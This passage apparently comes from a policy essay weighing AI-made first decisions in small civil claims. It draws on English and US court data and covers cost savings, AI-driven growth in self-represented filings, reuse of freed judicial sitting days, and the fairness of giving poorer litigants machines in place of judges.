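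More money would help, but Arbel doubts that governments would provide enough. Even if AI replaced all of America's legal aid and its $2.7 billion budget went to the federal courts, their budget would grow by only about 30%. He wants courts to adopt AI themselves, but he considers fully automated judging a distraction and prefers tools that summarise files and answer a judge's questions about them.

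The arithmetic partly supports him. A court that sends a quarter of its cases to AI and saves 56 on each saves an average of 14 across all its cases. A tool that made every case 13% cheaper would save about as much, before counting the cost of the tool, and a judge would still decide every case. But 13% may be hard to reach in small claims, because a summary can't do much to shorten a two-hour hearing spent mostly listening to people.

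### What has happened to filings so far

American federal courts have seen a sharp rise in people suing without a lawyer. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) summarises a paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who counted about 23,000 new suits of this kind a year between 2005 and 2022, excluding those brought by prisoners. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, and 2026 had already seen 29,323 by May. Courts weren't finishing these cases any faster, and the total number of docket entries from their first 180 days was 158% above the average before AI, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*.

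AI probably explains much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found that the share with AI-written text had gone from almost nothing to over 18% in 2026. Applied to the 2025 filings, that would be about 7,500 suits, or 40% of the increase since 2022. The real share could be much higher, because detectors miss a lot and people can ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which covers about 2.8 million filings, reports that 13.9% of complaints that didn't use a standard form were flagged for AI text. It also found more AI-style drafting among first-time filers than among repeat ones, which is what one would expect if AI were bringing in people who wouldn't otherwise have sued.

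The 80% rise added only about 9% to all non-prisoner civil filings, far less than the 104% that would cancel the savings in the example. But courts are unlikely to send all their cases to AI. If a court sends only a quarter, its average cost falls from 110 to 96, and 15% more cases of every kind would cancel the saving.

England's County Court has come close to that kind of growth. Claims rose by 12% in 2025, and the 571,250 claims in April to June 2026 were a quarterly record, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Chatbots may have little to do with it. Claims under £500 drove the increase in money claims in late 2025, which suggests that companies were collecting debts in bulk. Trials also rose by 12% in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 they were 10% lower than a year earlier, so there is no clear boom in the cases that take up judges'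 time.

Growth in filings reduces the savings only when people bring claims because the court has become quicker or cheaper. Estonia's experience with payment orders suggests there could be many such claims. If chatbots instead doubled the number of claims whatever the court did, a court with only human judges would have to spend 220 for every 110 it spends now, while a court that used AI for every first decision would spend 108. AI-only decisions would then save more than if filings had not grown.

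### When more cases are a good thing

The formula counts the cost of each new claim but not the value of deciding it. If the housekeeper gives up on her $300, the court spends less, but she is $300 worse off and her employers have learned that they can do it again. In the example, when the savings reach zero, the court is deciding twice as many disputes for the same money, which is a success if many of the new claims are valid.

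It is hard to say how many of these claims are valid. Self-represented plaintiffs in the federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Some of those claims were surely hopeless, but others may have failed because the plaintiff had no lawyer and missed a deadline or left out a necessary fact. AI should help with the second group, though Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a surge in filings without a clear rise in wins. One litigant it interviewed, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI "a game changer", but he is a software engineering manager at Google and may not be typical of the people whom courts have shut out.

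Weak claims also cost defendants money. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reported a finding by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. Debt collectors can use the same AI tools, and more debt claims against people who never reply would not improve access to justice. A court could judge the new filings better by who brings them and how often they succeed than by their number.

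### What the saved days could buy

If AI decided 10,000 small claims and 4,000 came back for a fresh hearing, judges would avoid 6,000 hearings. At 2.6 a day, and after setting aside time for the audit, that frees about 2,200 sitting days a year. The court could spend them in several ways:

- Larger civil trials. At 4.5 days each, which is probably too many, the court could hold about 490 more, an increase of 4%.
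- Family cases. The days would add 2.3% to the 96,100 that the justice secretary, Lammy (2026), allocated to the family courts for 2026–27.
- Checking default judgments. Judges could re-examine a random 1,000 of them in about 390 days, even if each took as long as a small claims trial. England would then have some idea of how many of its 1.12 million default judgments are wrong.

The 2,200 days saved would help the Crown Court less, though it has the best-known backlog. In principle, that is enough time to finish about 2,300 criminal cases, or 3% of the backlog. But the district judges who hear small claims don't normally run jury trials. Ministers have also removed the financial limit on Crown Court sitting days for 2026–27, so the money saved wouldn't pay for anything there that the government wasn't already willing to fund. The Crown Court's problem is finding enough judges, lawyers and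 usable courtrooms.

These savings are modest. Even if AI made the first decision in all 41,000 small claims that now go to trial, including those that depend on who is telling the truth, this would free only about 9,500 days, or 12% of the civil allocation.

Mediation may save as much time as the smaller scheme, with far fewer legal problems. The Ministry of Justice expected compulsory mediation to save between 1,406 and 5,156 sitting days a year, depending on whether 15% or 55% of cases settled, and its best guess was 35%. HMCTS has since reported a settlement rate of 30%, which would save about 2,800 days by the ministry's method. A court considering AI-only decisions should compare them with cheaper reforms such as mediation, as well as with doing nothing.

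### Whether the courts would keep the savings

Each year ministers and senior judges agree how many days the courts will sit. Lammy's figures for the civil courts barely change, from 80,200 days in 2026–27 to 79,200 and then 80,600. If AI freed 2,200 days, ministers could keep the allocation the same and let judges hear other cases, or cut it and save the money.

The government promised to use the days freed by mediation across the County Court rather than turn them into cash. The early results are mixed. In late 2025 the typical small claim reached trial 6.4 weeks sooner than a year earlier, but by the second quarter of 2026 the wait was slightly longer than a year earlier. A rise in claims may have used up the freed time, and the waiting-time figures exclude cases that settle in mediation.

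England's largest attempt to save money through technology was the court Reform Programme, which moved many services online. HMCTS reports that savings, mainly from the programme's completion, offset new spending in 2025–26. This could mean that the new systems made the courts cheaper to run, or just that HMCTS was no longer paying to build them. Total spending still rose by 11% that year. Some of the increase went on more sitting days and repairs, which is consistent with the savings staying in the courts. But HMCTS's statement is too general to show that the programme freed any judges.

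English law offers some protection, because the courts must reinvest the fees they collect. Civil fees brought in £621 million in 2025–26, against civil spending of £721 million. But the rule does not cover savings, so if AI made civil cases cheaper, ministers could reduce the £100 million that taxpayers contribute without breaking it.

Income from fees might also fall. The ministry expected to lose about 15p in hearing fees for every pound that mediation saved, and an AI court that held fewer hearings would lose fees too. A promise to reinvest would be much easier to check if ministers wrote the number of judges' days they expected to free into the annual agreement and reported where judges spent them.

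### Judges for the rich and machines for the poor

Courts would probably start with small claims, and perhaps benefit appeals, because less money is at stake. A dispute over a tenant's deposit would go to an AI system, while a dispute between two banks would go to a judge. Even if the AI system were more accurate, the tenant could reasonably feel that the state had decided her case didn't deserve a person's attention. Charging a fee for a new hearing before a judge would make this worse, because only people who could afford the fee would get one.

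The division wouldn't be quite that neat, because businesses make up 58% of the parties in small money claims, so many companies would also have their cases decided by AI. The present system isn't equal either. In late 2025, only the claimant had a lawyer in 41% of defended claims, and only the defendant did in 3%. But a company with hundreds of small claims can treat a wrong decision as a routine business expense, while the tenant may have only one case in her life.

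Making the fresh hearing free would answer much of the objection, but it would reduce the savings. By the formula, if free hearings raised the share of people who ask for one from 40% to 70%, the saving would fall from 56 to roughly 23 per case. The court would still save money, but not enough to cover much growth in filings.

Supporters of AI-only decisions can also reply that many poor people's legal problems now never reach a judge. The housekeeper in Queens, for example, may get no decision unless an AI makes it. Arbel cites a finding that low-income Americans get little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. British figures are harder to find because, as Sargeant points out, a legal problem that never reaches an adviser or a court usually leaves no record.

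This is a good reason to offer AI decisions to people who currently get nothing, but a weaker reason to take judges away from the people in 41,000 small claims who have one. By this reasoning, England should start with the defendants in its 1.12 million default judgments, since no judge has considered whether they owe the money. Having an AI system read the claimants' documents and refer doubtful claims to a judge would cost money rather than save it. Even at £5 a claim, the reading would cost £5.6 million a year, more than the saving from 10,000 small claims. If the system referred one claim in a hundred, those 11,000 cases would take judges about 4,300 sitting days, roughly twice as many as the small claims scheme would free.
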